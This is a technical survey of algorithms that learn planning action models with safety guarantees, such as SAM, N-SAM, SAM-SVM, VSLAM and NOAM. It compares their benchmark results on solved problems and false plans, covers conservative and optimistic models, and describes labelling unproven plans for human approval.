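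The model is also reusable, because it contains no goals. The traces may come from other tasks and need not have reached any particular goal. The hospital can correct a goal, add a constraint or penalise side effects without collecting new traces, and the new plans will be just as sound. The guarantee of solving most problems may no longer hold, because new goals and constraints change the problems.

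These replies are correct, but their usefulness depends on which fluents the model includes. In their paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues point out that a model with a large vocabulary may reveal side effects that nobody thought of. But SAM can use only the fluents in its log, and a larger vocabulary requires more data. At ε = 0.05, SAM's bound rises by about 44 traces for each way an action's parameters can fill a new fluent. This modest increase is worth accepting for a fluent such as the battery's charge, because the guarantee is false without it.

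### A checklist for a certified plan

- List the facts that could stop an action or change its result, such as battery charge and locked doors. Add any that are missing from the log.
- Ask the operators what each action changes besides the recorded fluents.
- Read the whole predicted final state, not just the part that the goal mentions.
- Find out what makes each fluent in the goal become true in the log.
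- Look for transitions that worked but were dangerous, and learn the model without them.
- Write the remaining dangers as constraints, and check that the states between actions would reveal a violation.
- Compare the plan's cost with what an operator would have done.
- Find out what has changed on site since the date of the oldest trace.

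## Testing conservative learners against unconstrained ones

The safety proof covers every plan made with a conservative model, but it doesn't show how many problems a planner can solve with that model, or how often plans made with a looser model would fail. Researchers have to measure both, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two learners.

### What to measure

Most papers compare the learned model with the true one, entry by entry. *TempAMLSI* (2021) describes the most common measure, syntactic error, which is the number of missing or extra preconditions and effects divided by the number of possible ones. Other papers report syntactic precision (the share of learned preconditions that are real) and syntactic recall (the share of real preconditions that the learner found).

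Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, argue that similarity is a poor guide to whether a model is useful. They define two other groups of measures:

- Predictive power compares the model with the environment over a set of test states. Applicability precision is the share of permitted actions that are possible, and applicability recall is the share of possible actions that the model permits. Similar figures cover the predicted effects.
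- Problem-solving ability depends on the plans. The problem-solving rate is the share of test problems for which a planner finds a working plan within set limits on time and memory. The false-plan rate is the share for which it finds a plan that fails.

Two models of the truck domain show how similarity can mislead. SAM's model, learned from the four-step delivery trace, has one needless precondition per action, such as "truck not at y" for driving. The faulty model lacks the precondition "truck at x" for loading and unloading. Over the 12 physically possible states and the 18 delivery problems, they score as follows:

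| Measure | SAM's model | Faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences from the true model | 3 extra preconditions | 2 missing preconditions |
| Applicability precision | 100% | 56% |
| Applicability recall | 100% | 100% |
| Problems solved | 18 | 0 |
| False plans | 0 | 18 |

The faulty model has the lower syntactic error, but every plan made with it fails. SAM's extra preconditions do no harm because they hold whenever the real ones do.

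Applicability precision detects the fault here, but it can miss others because the test states usually come from plans made with the true model. Stern and colleagues point out that planning with a faulty model can lead systematically to the states where that model is wrong. A model that wrongly permits a single shortcut might have 99% precision, and the planner could still use the shortcut in every plan.

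The two problem-solving measures capture this only when read together. A model with no actions, for example, produces no false plans. Both rates also depend on the planner, the time limit and the computer.

A false-plan rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a plan can succeed even when the model makes false predictions. If the hospital robot's model lacked the effect "fridge open", the insulin would still arrive and the plan would count as a success. Jewett and colleagues therefore report predictive power alongside their other results.

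Measuring precision or counting false plans requires trying actions that may fail. Mordoch and colleagues ran 200 random actions on each test problem and made sure a quarter were impossible. This is easy in a simulator. Where failures are unacceptable, engineers can measure only recall, by checking the model against new successful traces.

### SAM against FAMA in 2021

The first test of SAM measured how much data the algorithm needs to recover the true model. Juba and colleagues generated problems in twelve domains from the International Planning Competition and solved them with the true model. They gave the transitions from these solutions one at a time to SAM and to FAMA, and stopped each learner when its model was equivalent to the true one.

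SAM needed one trace in every domain except Parking, where it needed two. FAMA needed up to four. On the largest Floortile task, with two robots on a five-by-four grid of tiles, SAM needed 16 transitions and FAMA needed 52. The two tied in Hanoi and N-puzzle, where both needed one to three transitions.

The test covers only domains that satisfy injective binding. Its stopping rule uses the true model, so a real user wouldn't know when to stop. That matters less with SAM, whose model is safe at every stage. But FAMA can reach the true model and then move away from it as more data arrive. The researchers made no plans with the intermediate models, so the test doesn't show how often plans made with FAMA's models would have failed.

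### A shared set of benchmarks

For years, researchers chose their own domains and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *Envisioning a Domain Learning Track for the IPC* (Behnke and Bercher, 2024) proposed a competition in which learning algorithms would work without human help. Stern and colleagues then released AMLGym, a benchmark suite with 20 classical domains from earlier competitions. Its documentation now also lists active learners, which choose their own actions instead of relying on recorded traces.

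Stern and colleagues used the suite to compare SAM with three learners that have no safety guarantee. OffLAM can handle gaps in the traces, while NOLAM and the neural network ROSAME can handle noise. Each learner got ten traces per domain, made by a simulated agent that took a random action about a fifth of the time. The test set had up to ten problems per domain. Averaged over the 20 domains, the results are:

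| Learner | Syntactic precision of preconditions | Problems solved | False plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM | 61% | 80% | 0% |
| OffLAM | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| NOLAM | 54% | 75% | 5% |
| ROSAME | 85% | 54% | 17% |

ROSAME's preconditions were much more similar to the true ones than SAM's were, but its models solved fewer problems and produced more false plans. The comparison put ROSAME at a disadvantage because the traces contained no noise and the researchers did not tune its settings.

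OffLAM solved every problem in 18 of the 20 domains, but all its plans failed in the other two. In Childsnack, the preconditions it learned had a syntactic precision of 97%, and 92% of the actions it permitted were possible. The one precondition it missed involves a constant (a particular object named in the domain), and OffLAM doesn't support constants.

The other failure, in Goldminer, resembles the example of the truck door that shuts by itself. An action makes a certain fact false, but the fact was already false whenever the action appeared in the traces. OffLAM therefore missed the effect, and later steps of its plans failed. SAM missed the effect too, but it kept the negation of the fact as a precondition and solved every problem.

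#### The price of negative preconditions

SAM did badly in four domains, solving 20% of problems in Rovers, 10% in Elevators and none in NoMystery and TPP, mainly because its learned models included needless negative preconditions. None of the 20 domains needs negative preconditions, and OffLAM assumes there are none. This assumption therefore helps OffLAM on these domains, but it could produce false plans in domains that do need them.

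An engineer who knows the domain well can sometimes make this assumption without losing the guarantee. Dropping the negative preconditions is safe if the action needs none and every fact it makes false is one of its preconditions. Each such fact is then true before the action and false afterwards, so the learner sees the effect the first time it observes the action. The condition on effects holds in 17 of the 20 domains, and Goldminer is one of the exceptions.

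The results for SAM also show why applicability recall can't replace a planning test. In Elevators, SAM's model permitted 87% of the possible actions but solved only 10% of the problems. In Satellite, it permitted 77% of the actions and solved all the problems. Planning success depends on whether the plans need the missing actions.

#### Two surprising results

The suite includes eleven of the twelve domains from 2021, some in slightly different versions. In five of them (Depots, Floortile, Grippers, Parking and Satellite), SAM's models still ruled out 4% to 23% of the possible actions after ten traces. In 2021, SAM had matched the true model in the corresponding domains after only one or two traces. Stern and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but it is a reason not to expect two traces to be enough in general.

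SAM's preconditions should also include all the real ones, which would make its syntactic recall 100%. The reported recall is lower in four domains: 98% in Goldminer, 90% in Childsnack, 88% in Rovers and 78% in TPP. These are the only domains in the suite that violate injective binding, so SAM's proof doesn't cover them. SAM still produced no false plans in them.

### Inventing failures to learn from

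Numeric domains are a harder test for conservative learners, because N-SAM permits an action only inside the convex hull of the recorded values. Watted, Mordoch and Stern (2026), in *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations*, gave up the safety guarantee to solve more problems. Their learner, SAM-SVM, generates examples of states in which an action would fail. It then applies a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of points, until the boundaries separate all the recorded successes from the generated failures. It uses these boundaries as the numeric preconditions. SAM-SVM learns numeric effects by linear regression, as N-SAM does.

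SAM-SVM can invent failures in two ways. Expanded Convex Hull (ECH) enlarges N-SAM's hull and treats random points on the surface of the larger shape as failures. If c is the centre of the hull and v is one of its corners, the new corner is

v′ = c + (1 + ε)(v − c)

where ε sets the amount of enlargement. Take the three recorded drives with fuel and distance (5, 2), (8, 3) and (6, 5). With ε = 0.3, the corners move to about (4.6, 1.6), (8.5, 2.9) and (5.9, 5.5). The truck has enough fuel at every point of the larger triangle, so all the invented failures are drives that would have worked. The learned model is still too strict, but it permits a little more than N-SAM's. If a recorded drive had emptied the tank, the larger triangle would have crossed the true limit, and the model might have permitted drives without enough fuel.

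The alternative, Not Used Observations (NUO), labels a state as a failure for an action if the operator took a different action there and the state lies outside the hull. If the operator loaded a package when the tank was nearly empty, NUO labels that state as one where the truck couldn't drive. The label is sometimes right, but the operator may have simply wanted to load the package. NUO also finds few failures for an action that dominates the traces, because the operator rarely did anything else.

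SAM-SVM also deletes every negative Boolean precondition that SAM learns. Watted and colleagues did this after finding that, in the delivery domain Driverlog, SAM had added six needless negative preconditions to driving a truck and three to walking. They accept that the deletion removes the guarantee in some domains.

The experiments also included a hybrid, which first looks for a plan with N-SAM's model and uses SAM-SVM's only if it finds none. The other competitor was PlanMiner, an earlier learner with no safety guarantee, designed for noisy and incomplete traces. PlanMiner searches for formulas that fit the effects, lists comparisons between pairs of numeric quantities that fit the data, and uses a rule-based classifier to choose among them.

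### Results in eight numeric domains

Watted and colleagues generated problems in eight domains, solved them with two numeric planners using the true model, and sampled 100 solved problems per domain. They used 80 for training and 20 for testing, with five-fold cross-validation. The learners got between 10 and 50 traces. The planners had ten minutes per test problem, which the hybrid split equally between its two models. The plan checker VAL tested every plan against the true model.

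This table gives the results with 50 traces. Each cell lists the percentage of problems solved, then the percentage with false plans. ECH uses ε = 0.01.

| Domain | N-SAM | PlanMiner | SAM-SVM (NUO) | SAM-SVM (ECH) | Hybrid (NUO) | Hybrid (ECH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counters | 80 / 0 | 57 / 37 | 85 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 81 / 0 |
| Depots | 66 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 94 / 2 | 79 / 0 | 96 / 1 | 79 / 0 |
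| Driverlog | 57 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 68 / 0 |
| Farmland | 95 / 0 | 12 / 73 | 26 / 73 | 94 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 95 / 0 |
| Minecraft | 12 / 13 | crashed | 65 / 5 | 31 / 0 | 65 / 5 | 31 / 0 |
| Rovers | 49 / 0 | 54 / 45 | 62 / 35 | 81 / 0 | 69 / 28 | 81 / 0 |
| Sailing | 97 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 2 / 54 | 96 / 4 | 96 / 1 |
| Satellite | 6 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 37 / 35 | 32 / 2 | 39 / 33 | 30 / 2 |

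No learner does best in every domain. N-SAM is far ahead of PlanMiner in Sailing and Farmland but far behind in Satellite, Driverlog and Depots. Watted and colleagues call the hybrid with NUO the most robust, and it solved the most problems on average, 78%. But 9% of its test problems ended in a false plan. The hybrid with ECH solved 70%, compared with 58% for N-SAM, and had false plans on 0.4%, so it looks like the better choice where failures have serious consequences.

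#### Too few conditions or too many

The number of numeric preconditions explains much of the difference between N-SAM and PlanMiner. The true numbers below follow from averages that Mordoch and colleagues give for the same domains. The learned numbers are averages over the five folds:

| Domain | True model | N-SAM | PlanMiner | PlanMiner's false plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverlog | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0% |
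| Depots | 1 | 808 | 0 | 4% |
| Satellite | 2 | 3,308 | 3 | 0% |
| Farmland | 2 | 15 | 0.7 | 73% |
| Counters | 4 | 51 | 2 | 37% |
| Sailing | 4 | 95 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Rovers | 9 | 52 | 0 | 45% |

PlanMiner produced false plans in exactly the domains where it learned fewer preconditions than the true model has. It does well when there is little to learn. In Depots, it missed the only numeric precondition, but this made just 4% of the plans false, presumably because most plans meet that condition anyway.

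N-SAM has the opposite problem. Actions in Satellite can involve up to six numeric quantities, and a hull in six dimensions can have a huge number of sides, each of which becomes a precondition. Such a model can fail because it is too strict or because the planner runs out of time. Watted and colleagues don't report these causes separately, so it isn't clear how many of the unsolved Satellite problems a faster planner could solve. They do blame time-outs for cases in which extra traces lowered the problem-solving rate.

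In Sailing, only the action of saving a person has numeric preconditions, and these are strict. Enlarging the hull by even 1% led to false plans on 54% of problems. This may be partly because plans tend to end at the edge of the region where the model permits the rescue, since the boat doesn't need to go any further. That edge is where a learned model is most likely to be wrong.

NUO failed in Farmland because nearly all the recorded actions were slow moves. The traces had too few other actions from which to invent failures for the slow move, so SAM-SVM did not learn the move's numeric preconditions.

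#### What made the difference in Rovers

SAM-SVM's most impressive result was in Rovers, where the ECH version solved 81% of problems with no false plans, compared with 49% for N-SAM. The invented failures may have contributed little to this result, because the hull barely grows with ε = 0.01 and SAM-SVM learned about as many numeric preconditions as N-SAM (55 and 52). Deleting the negative Boolean preconditions probably mattered more, since those preconditions also limited SAM in the classical version of Rovers.

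Counters fits this explanation. It has no Boolean fluents, so there are no negative preconditions to delete, and the two methods solved nearly the same share of problems (81% and 80%). Watted and colleagues didn't test N-SAM with only the negative preconditions deleted, which would settle the question. The classical version of Rovers meets the two conditions for deleting them safely, but it violates injective binding, so SAM's proof doesn't cover it with or without them. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement requires giving up the guarantee.

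#### When the hybrid falls back

The hybrid's two sources of plans differ greatly in reliability, which its average false-plan rate doesn't show. In Rovers, N-SAM alone solves 49% of problems. The NUO hybrid solves another 20% but returns false plans for 28%, so more than half of the plans from its fallback model fail. This estimate is approximate because N-SAM has only five minutes in the hybrid. An operator should know which model produced a plan before deciding whether to run it.

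In principle, the hybrid can solve every problem that SAM-SVM solves. But with half the time for each model, it sometimes solved slightly fewer. In Driverlog, for example, the rate with NUO fell from 75% to 72%.

#### False plans from a safe learner

N-SAM's proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the 13% false plans in Minecraft. The researchers had set the planners to accept numeric errors of up to 0.1, and these errors accumulated over a plan. VAL allowed the same tolerance and still rejected the plans. The plans also failed when the researchers checked them against N-SAM's own model, so the planner had not followed the model it was given.

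Checking each plan against the learned model before execution would have caught these errors and turned the false plans into "no plan" answers. The hybrid had fewer false plans in Minecraft than N-SAM, although it is supposed to return N-SAM's plan whenever there is one. The hybrid may have included such a check, but the published description doesn't mention one.

### Zero false plans in a finite test

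SAM-SVM's zero in Rovers doesn't provide the same assurance as N-SAM's zero in the table. The calculation that gave 59 fresh traces for a 5% limit also gives the rule of three: after n independent tests without a false plan, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of false plans is below about 3/n.

The number of independent tests in Rovers is uncertain. Five folds with 20 different test problems each would make 100 tests and put the limit at 3%. But Watted and colleagues say they cross-validated on the training data, so all five folds may have used the same 20 test problems, which would put the limit at about 15%. The planner also found plans for only 81% of the problems. As a share of the plans it returned, the limit is about 4% with 100 different problems and 19% with 20.

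These limits apply only to similar problems and the same planners. They are also too favourable if someone picks the best of several settings after seeing the results, and SAM-SVM had five settings. The setting with no false plans in Rovers produced them on 54% of problems in Sailing, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence about another.

N-SAM's proof applies to every problem in the domain and to any planner that follows the model exactly. Its weakness is that it depends on assumptions, which tests can help check, as in Minecraft. Testing can't easily replace the proof when failures have to be very rare. SAM-SVM would have to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one problem in 1,000 leads to a false plan.

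## Using a conservative and an optimistic model together

When a planner finds no plan with a conservative model, either the problem has no solution or the model is too strict. An optimistic model can often show which is true. It permits an action wherever the records don't rule it out, so a problem with no plan under this model has no solution. To learn a useful optimistic model, the learner needs records of failed actions as well as successful ones.

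### Version spaces

The idea behind learning both models together goes back to *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977). A version space is the set of all hypotheses that fit the data, and each new positive or negative example eliminates the ones that conflict with it. Mitchell used the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

A version space is usually too large to list. But if the learner orders the hypotheses from strict to permissive, it needs to store only the strictest and most permissive ones that fit the data, because everything in between also fits.

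VSLAM, the algorithm in Aineto and Scala's *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keeps one version space for each action's preconditions and another for its effects. Suppose three fluents might matter for driving from A to B: p (battery charged), q (package on the truck) and r (door open). Two drives succeed and one fails:

| Evidence | Pessimistic precondition | Optimistic precondition | Candidates left |
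| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All six literals | None | 64 |
| Success with p, q, not r | p, q, not r | None | 8 |
| Success with p, not q, not r | p, not r | None | 4 |
| Failure with not p, q, not r | p, not r | p | 2 |

The door was shut during the failed attempt, so the flat battery must have caused the failure. This rules out driving in all four states with a flat battery. Driving is certain to work in the two states with a charged battery and a shut door. The two states with a charged battery (p) and an open door (r) remain undecided.

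#### The update rules

After an action succeeds in state s, VSLAM updates the pessimistic precondition as SAM does. It also discards any optimistic precondition containing a literal that is false in s. It then updates Stern and Juba's lower and upper bounds on the action's effects.

After a failure in s, VSLAM makes each optimistic precondition that permits s stricter. It adds one literal that is false in s and still belongs to the pessimistic precondition, and keeps a separate version for each possible choice. In symbols, with U for the set of optimistic preconditions and P for the pessimistic one:

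U := {h ∈ U : h ⊄ s} ∪ {h ∪ {l} : h ∈ U, h ⊆ s, l ∈ P \ s}

A failure tells the learner nothing about effects. It also never loosens the pessimistic precondition, so VSLAM's conservative model is the same as SAM's.

If the failed drive had started with a flat battery and an open door, either could have been the cause. VSLAM would then keep two optimistic preconditions, "battery charged" and "door shut", and the optimistic model would permit driving if either held. After twenty failures, each with two possible causes that no other failure shares, VSLAM would keep more than a million optimistic preconditions. Storing one clause per failure instead, such as "battery charged or door shut", takes only 20 clauses and permits driving in exactly the same states.

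pablocopete's *ASCAL*, a Python package, implements the algorithm.

### The best sound model and the best complete model

A model is complete in this setting if it includes every transition of the true model. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* proves that the version spaces give the best possible model of each kind:

- The pessimistic preconditions and the smallest sets of effects give the best sound model. It contains exactly the transitions that all consistent models share.
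- The optimistic preconditions and all the consistent sets of effects give the best complete model. It contains every transition that appears in at least one consistent model. Leaving one out could mean losing a transition that really exists.

The complete model usually doesn't fit the standard form of an action model. It may need either-or preconditions, and its actions may have several possible results. In the example, the door was shut before and after both successful drives, so driving might shut the door. If the truck sets off with its door open, the complete model has to allow for the door being either open or shut on arrival.

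An engineer can handle this by giving the planner a separate copy of the action for each precondition and result. A planner that looks for plans that work whichever result occurs would be the wrong choice, because it may find nothing even when a real plan exists. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

### Three possible answers

With both models, a planner can give three answers:

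| Result of the search | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| The conservative model has a plan | The plan is guaranteed to work |
| The complete model has no plan | No plan exists |
| Only the complete model has a plan | Undecided |

Suppose driving from A to B is the only action, and the goal is to get the truck to B. If the battery is charged and the door is shut, the planner returns a plan that is guaranteed to work. If the battery is flat, it proves that no plan exists. If the battery is charged but the door is open, it cannot determine whether a plan exists.

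Proving that no plan exists requires a complete search, so a search that times out doesn't prove it. The proof also requires evidence about every action. If the log contains no successful use of an action, the complete model has to allow that action every possible effect on its parameters, and almost any goal involving those parameters may appear reachable. A single successful use rules out most of these possible effects. Aineto and Scala started all their tests of NASCAL, the later version for numeric domains, with one successful demonstration of each action.

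Some problems stay undecided even though the data prove them unsolvable. Suppose again that the failed drive had both a flat battery and an open door. A plan might need one drive with a flat battery and a shut door, and another with a charged battery and an open door. Each drive is possible under some consistent model, but no consistent model permits both. The complete model still accepts the plan because it checks each step separately. The conservative model has no similar weakness, because it accepts every plan that works under all consistent models.

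The two models also bound the true optimal plan cost, with the lowest plan cost under the conservative model as the upper bound and the lowest under the complete model as the lower bound. If the bounds are equal, the lowest-cost conservative plan is optimal. In the hospital, if the ramp gave a guaranteed twelve-minute route and the lift a possible one-minute route, staff might find it worthwhile to demonstrate the lift. In NASCAL's tests, the bounds met almost immediately in Counters and Block-grouping but approached each other slowly in Sailing and Shapes.

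### When the two boundaries meet

When an action's pessimistic and optimistic preconditions match, only one candidate is left, and it must be the true precondition. In the example, one attempt to drive with a charged battery and an open door would make them match, whether it succeeded or failed. SAM has no such test for when to stop, because an empty precondition fits any set of successes.

VSLAM applies the same test to effects, but some effects can never pass it. For example, loading requires the truck to be at x and doesn't move it, so "truck at x" is true before and after every load, and we can't rule out from any log that loading makes it true. Still, every undecided effect is also a pessimistic precondition, so once the preconditions have converged and the log contains at least one success, all consistent models make the same predictions.

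The two models' preconditions may also never converge. SAM would drop the needless precondition "truck not at y" only after a drive that started with the truck in two places at once, which cannot happen. An engineer should therefore check whether the models still disagree about any physically possible state, instead of waiting for their preconditions to match.

### When no hypothesis is left

A version space collapses when no hypothesis fits all the data. Either the data contain an error or the true model doesn't have the assumed form.

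After the truck that can run on petrol or a battery has driven once on each alone, SAM has deleted both conditions. If the truck then fails to drive without either, in otherwise identical circumstances, no list of preconditions is consistent with all three attempts. The hospital robot with the unrecorded battery would also cause a collapse, because its log would contain a success and a failure from the same recorded state.

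Successful traces alone reveal neither problem. Running any failures in the log through VSLAM is therefore worthwhile, even if the planner will use only the conservative model. If the log has no failures, the collapse may come only after a supposedly guaranteed plan has failed. Even if the model doesn't collapse, the assumptions may not hold, because the log may not include a failure that would show the violation.

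A misread value can also eliminate the true precondition without causing a collapse, leaving several wrong ones and no warning. *Generalizing Version Spaces* describes the requirement of strict consistency with the data as a fundamental limitation of the method. It partially overcomes this by building separate version spaces and intersecting them, which allows candidates that don't fit every example. VSLAM does not include this extension.

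### How the pair performed

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* tests VSLAM on four competition domains. The original domains were too easy because there were hardly any new transitions to learn from after two problems, so the researchers added parameters to the actions. This increased the number of distinct successful demonstrations by a factor of 10 to 30. They took successes from the solutions to 20 problems per domain and created failures by trying impossible actions in the states those solutions passed through. They used half of the data for learning and half for testing.

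They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The conservative model always has perfect precision, and the complete model always has perfect recall. The complete model usually scored higher early on, but the conservative model overtook it with more data. The conservative model did better in domains with many failures per success, such as Blocks, and the complete model did better in Miconic and Satellite.

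The researchers explain this by saying that domains with many failures tend to have stricter preconditions, which are closer to the conservative model. But the test data also contribute to the pattern. If the test half has the same mix as the whole set, a model that permits everything gets these scores:

| Domain | Successes | Failures | F1 of a model that permits everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
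| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 0.13 |
| Driverlog | 169 | 903 | 0.27 |
| Miconic | 138 | 381 | 0.42 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 0.44 |

Before it has learned anything, the complete model therefore scores much lower in Blocks than in Satellite. F1 also doesn't measure the main benefit of having both models, which is how many problems get a definite answer, and the experiments did not count these problems.

### Learning by trying: NOAM

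VSLAM learns from whatever demonstrations it gets. NOAM, from Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, collects its own while solving a series of numeric planning problems. Each problem is one episode:

1. Look for a plan with the safe model, which N-SAM* learns from the successes. If there is one, execute it and end the episode.
2. Otherwise, look for a plan with an optimistic model and try to execute it. If it reaches the goal, end the episode.
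3. If there is no plan or an action fails, explore until the agent has made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts.

This approach assumes that the agent can detect failed actions and that these actions leave the state unchanged. The choice between a guaranteed model and looser alternatives depends partly on whether the agent can tolerate so many failures.

#### The optimistic learner

NOAM's optimistic learner, SVRAM, first identifies why each action failed. If the state before the action met all the safe model's Boolean preconditions, an unmet numeric precondition must have caused the failure, and if it met all the numeric ones, the cause must be an unmet Boolean precondition. If it met neither set in full, SVRAM sets the failure aside and tries again to find the cause at the end of the episode.

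For Boolean preconditions, SVRAM stores one clause per failure, which avoids the growth in VSLAM's sets. For numeric preconditions, it takes the failure closest to the successes and uses a support vector machine to draw a boundary between that failure and all the successes. It then removes every failure on the far side of the boundary and repeats until no failures are left.

Take the three successful drives with fuel and distance (5, 2), (8, 3) and (6, 5), and add a failed attempt at (4, 6). The boundary runs halfway between the failure and the nearest success, which gives the precondition

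2 × fuel − distance ≥ 4.5

SVRAM's model wrongly permits a trip of 7 with 6 units of fuel and wrongly forbids a trip of 2 with 3 units, so it is neither sound nor complete. Failing to find a plan with this model doesn't prove that none exists, so NOAM can't give the second of the three answers.

Mordoch and colleagues also prove that failures can't improve the safe model's numeric preconditions, so exploration helps there only by producing new successes.

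#### Choosing what to try

During exploration, NOAM prefers actions whose outcome is uncertain. It avoids an action if any of these conditions holds:

- The safe model permits it, so it is certain to work.
- The optimistic model's Boolean preconditions forbid it, so it is certain to fail.
- Adding the current numeric values to the hull of successes would enclose a known failure.

The last condition works because the true numeric region is convex. For example, a trip of 7 with 2 units of fuel, written (2, 7), must fail because the known failure (4, 6) lies halfway between it and the known success (6, 5).

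#### Results in nine domains

Mordoch and colleagues used 100 problems per domain, 80 for learning and 20 for testing, with five-fold cross-validation. They tested the final safe and optimistic models separately:

| Domain | Solved with safe model | Solved with optimistic model | Inapplicable plans with optimistic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counters | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| Depots | 71% | 94% | 1% |
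| Driverlog | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Farmland | 95% | 91% | 5% |
| Pogo (Minecraft) | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Rovers | 50% | 88% | 0% |
| Sailing | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Satellite | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sword (Minecraft) | 96% | 93% | 7% |

The safe model produced no inapplicable plans. In Farmland, a further 4% of plans missed a numeric goal because of rounding.

In Pogo, the optimistic model's applicability precision rounds to 100%, yet it led to an inapplicable plan on 76% of problems. Here too, plans run into model errors that rarely show up in a sample of test states. Trying the safe model first limits these failures, because the optimistic model is then used only for the 19% of problems that the safe model doesn't solve.

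The Sword domain shows why parts of the two models should not be combined. Crafting sticks adds four to the agent's supply, but during training the agent always had none before crafting, so both models learned that crafting sets the number to four. The safe model also requires the agent to have no sticks before crafting, so its prediction is correct. The optimistic model lacks this precondition, so it predicts that an agent with four sticks will still have four after crafting, when it would actually have eight.

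To see which parts of NOAM matter, the researchers removed some of them and measured the share of training problems each version solved. With only the safe model and random exploration, the agent solved 3% in Pogo and none in Sailing, while the full system solved 75% in Pogo and 67% in Sailing. The full system was best or joint best in seven domains. In Rovers, random exploration did better (67% against 56%), and in Satellite, a version without the safe model did slightly better (44% against 40%). Plans made with the safe model contain only actions that are certain to work, so executing them does little to improve the optimistic model.

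No earlier system learned numeric action models online, so the researchers compared NOAM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the two Minecraft domains. PPO solved 61% of problems in Sword and 1% in Pogo, well below the safe model. But 80 episodes is little training for PPO, which also works without the benefit of a built-in assumption that preconditions and effects are linear.

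### Which plans keep the guarantee

NOAM and the hybrid of N-SAM and SAM-SVM both fall back on a looser model when the conservative one yields no plan. In any such scheme, a plan carries the guarantee only if the whole plan is valid under the conservative model, meaning that every step is permitted in the state this model predicts and the goal holds at the end.

The conservative model's guarantee covers any plan that is valid under that model, however the plan was found. Before running a fallback plan from the optimistic model, the system should check it step by step against the conservative model, which is much easier than searching for a plan. In NOAM's Driverlog tests, the planner failed to solve 47% of the problems with the conservative model, always because it ran out of time. It solved all of those problems with the optimistic model, and some of the resulting plans may have passed this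 check.

The result of the check determines the label:

| Check | Label | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conservative model accepts the whole plan | Guaranteed | Run it, subject to the usual checks for harm |
| The complete model accepts it, but the conservative one doesn't | Unproven | Hold it for approval or a test in a simulator |
| The complete model rejects a step | Impossible | Discard it |

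A system with SVRAM instead of a complete model can't use the last label, because SVRAM may reject plans that work.

A label of "unproven" should name the first step that the conservative model rejects and that step's unmet preconditions, such as "drive with the door open, never observed", so that a person can judge the specific risk. It should also give the past failure rate of unproven plans in the same domain, since that rate ranges from 0% in Driverlog to 76% in Pogo.

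The steps before the first one the conservative model rejects will still run as predicted. After the rejected step, the predicted state may be wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover later steps, even if the conservative model would accept them in that state. If the agent can observe the real state after the rejected step, it can check the remaining steps from there, and they are guaranteed again if the conservative model accepts all of them.

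It is best to ask for approval before the plan starts, not just before the risky step, because the guaranteed steps may use up fuel or leave the truck somewhere it can't return from. A refusal at that point would come too late. If the version space collapses, the system should withdraw every label until someone finds the cause.

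## Choosing between a guaranteed model and monitoring with replanning

A conservative model prevents failed plans by allowing only actions that the records prove are safe. The alternative is to plan with a model that may be wrong, watch what happens and correct the model along the way. Stern and Juba note that in most earlier work, an agent replans when an action fails and may also refine its model.

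### The monitoring loop

1. Observe the current state and make a plan with the current model.
2. Take the next action, and compare the observed state with the predicted one.
3. If they match, continue with the plan.
4. If they differ, stop and correct the model. A failed action points to a missing precondition, and an unexpected result points to a missing or wrong effect.
5. Make a new plan from the state the agent is now in.

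The faulty truck model lacks the precondition "truck at x" for loading and unloading. When the truck is at A and must take a package from B to C, the planner's two-step plan fails at load(B). Earlier successful loads rule out every other explanation, so the learner adds "truck at x" to the preconditions of load. In the next plan, the truck drives to B and loads the package, but the plan omits the drive to C, so the unload step fails. The learner then repairs unload in the same way, and the third plan delivers the package.

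The agent failed twice before completing the delivery, and its model is now correct. This worked because the agent noticed each failure at once, neither failure did lasting harm, and the goal was still reachable afterwards. Monitoring with replanning is safe only when all three conditions hold. The monitor also checks only the facts in the model, so it would miss a fridge door left open if no fluent records whether the door is open.

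### When the first mismatch comes too late

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. An agent can enter one even when every observation matches its predictions.

Suppose loading requires a tail lift, which the agent can fit only at A. The truck has 6 units of fuel and nowhere to refuel. Driving from A to B takes 4 units, and driving from B to C takes 2. The correct plan is to fit the lift, drive to B, load, drive to C and unload, which uses all the fuel. A learned model without the precondition "lift fitted" leads to a shorter plan that skips the lift:

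| Step | Predicted state | Observed state | Goal still reachable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | Truck at A, 6 units of fuel | Yes |
| Drive to B | Truck at B, 2 units of fuel | The same | No |
| Load | Package on truck | Package still at B | No |

The monitor detects the failed load immediately, but the truck can't get back to A for the lift. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because the step that ruled out recovery was the drive, which the model predicted correctly.

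A domain has no such traps if the agent can always return to its starting state and the goal is reachable from there. The basic truck domain, with no fuel or tail lift, meets this condition. If the lift had been fitted for every recorded load, SAM would keep a fitted lift as a precondition, avoiding the problem.

### How many failures it takes to learn

Mehta and colleagues (2011) argue that agents may need to plan before their models are complete, and so have to interleave learning, planning and execution. Mehta and colleagues also restate Walsh and Littman's main result on learning by trial, which is that an agent can learn deterministic STRIPS actions with at most a polynomial number of wrong predictions about its plans if the number of preconditions per action is bounded by a constant.

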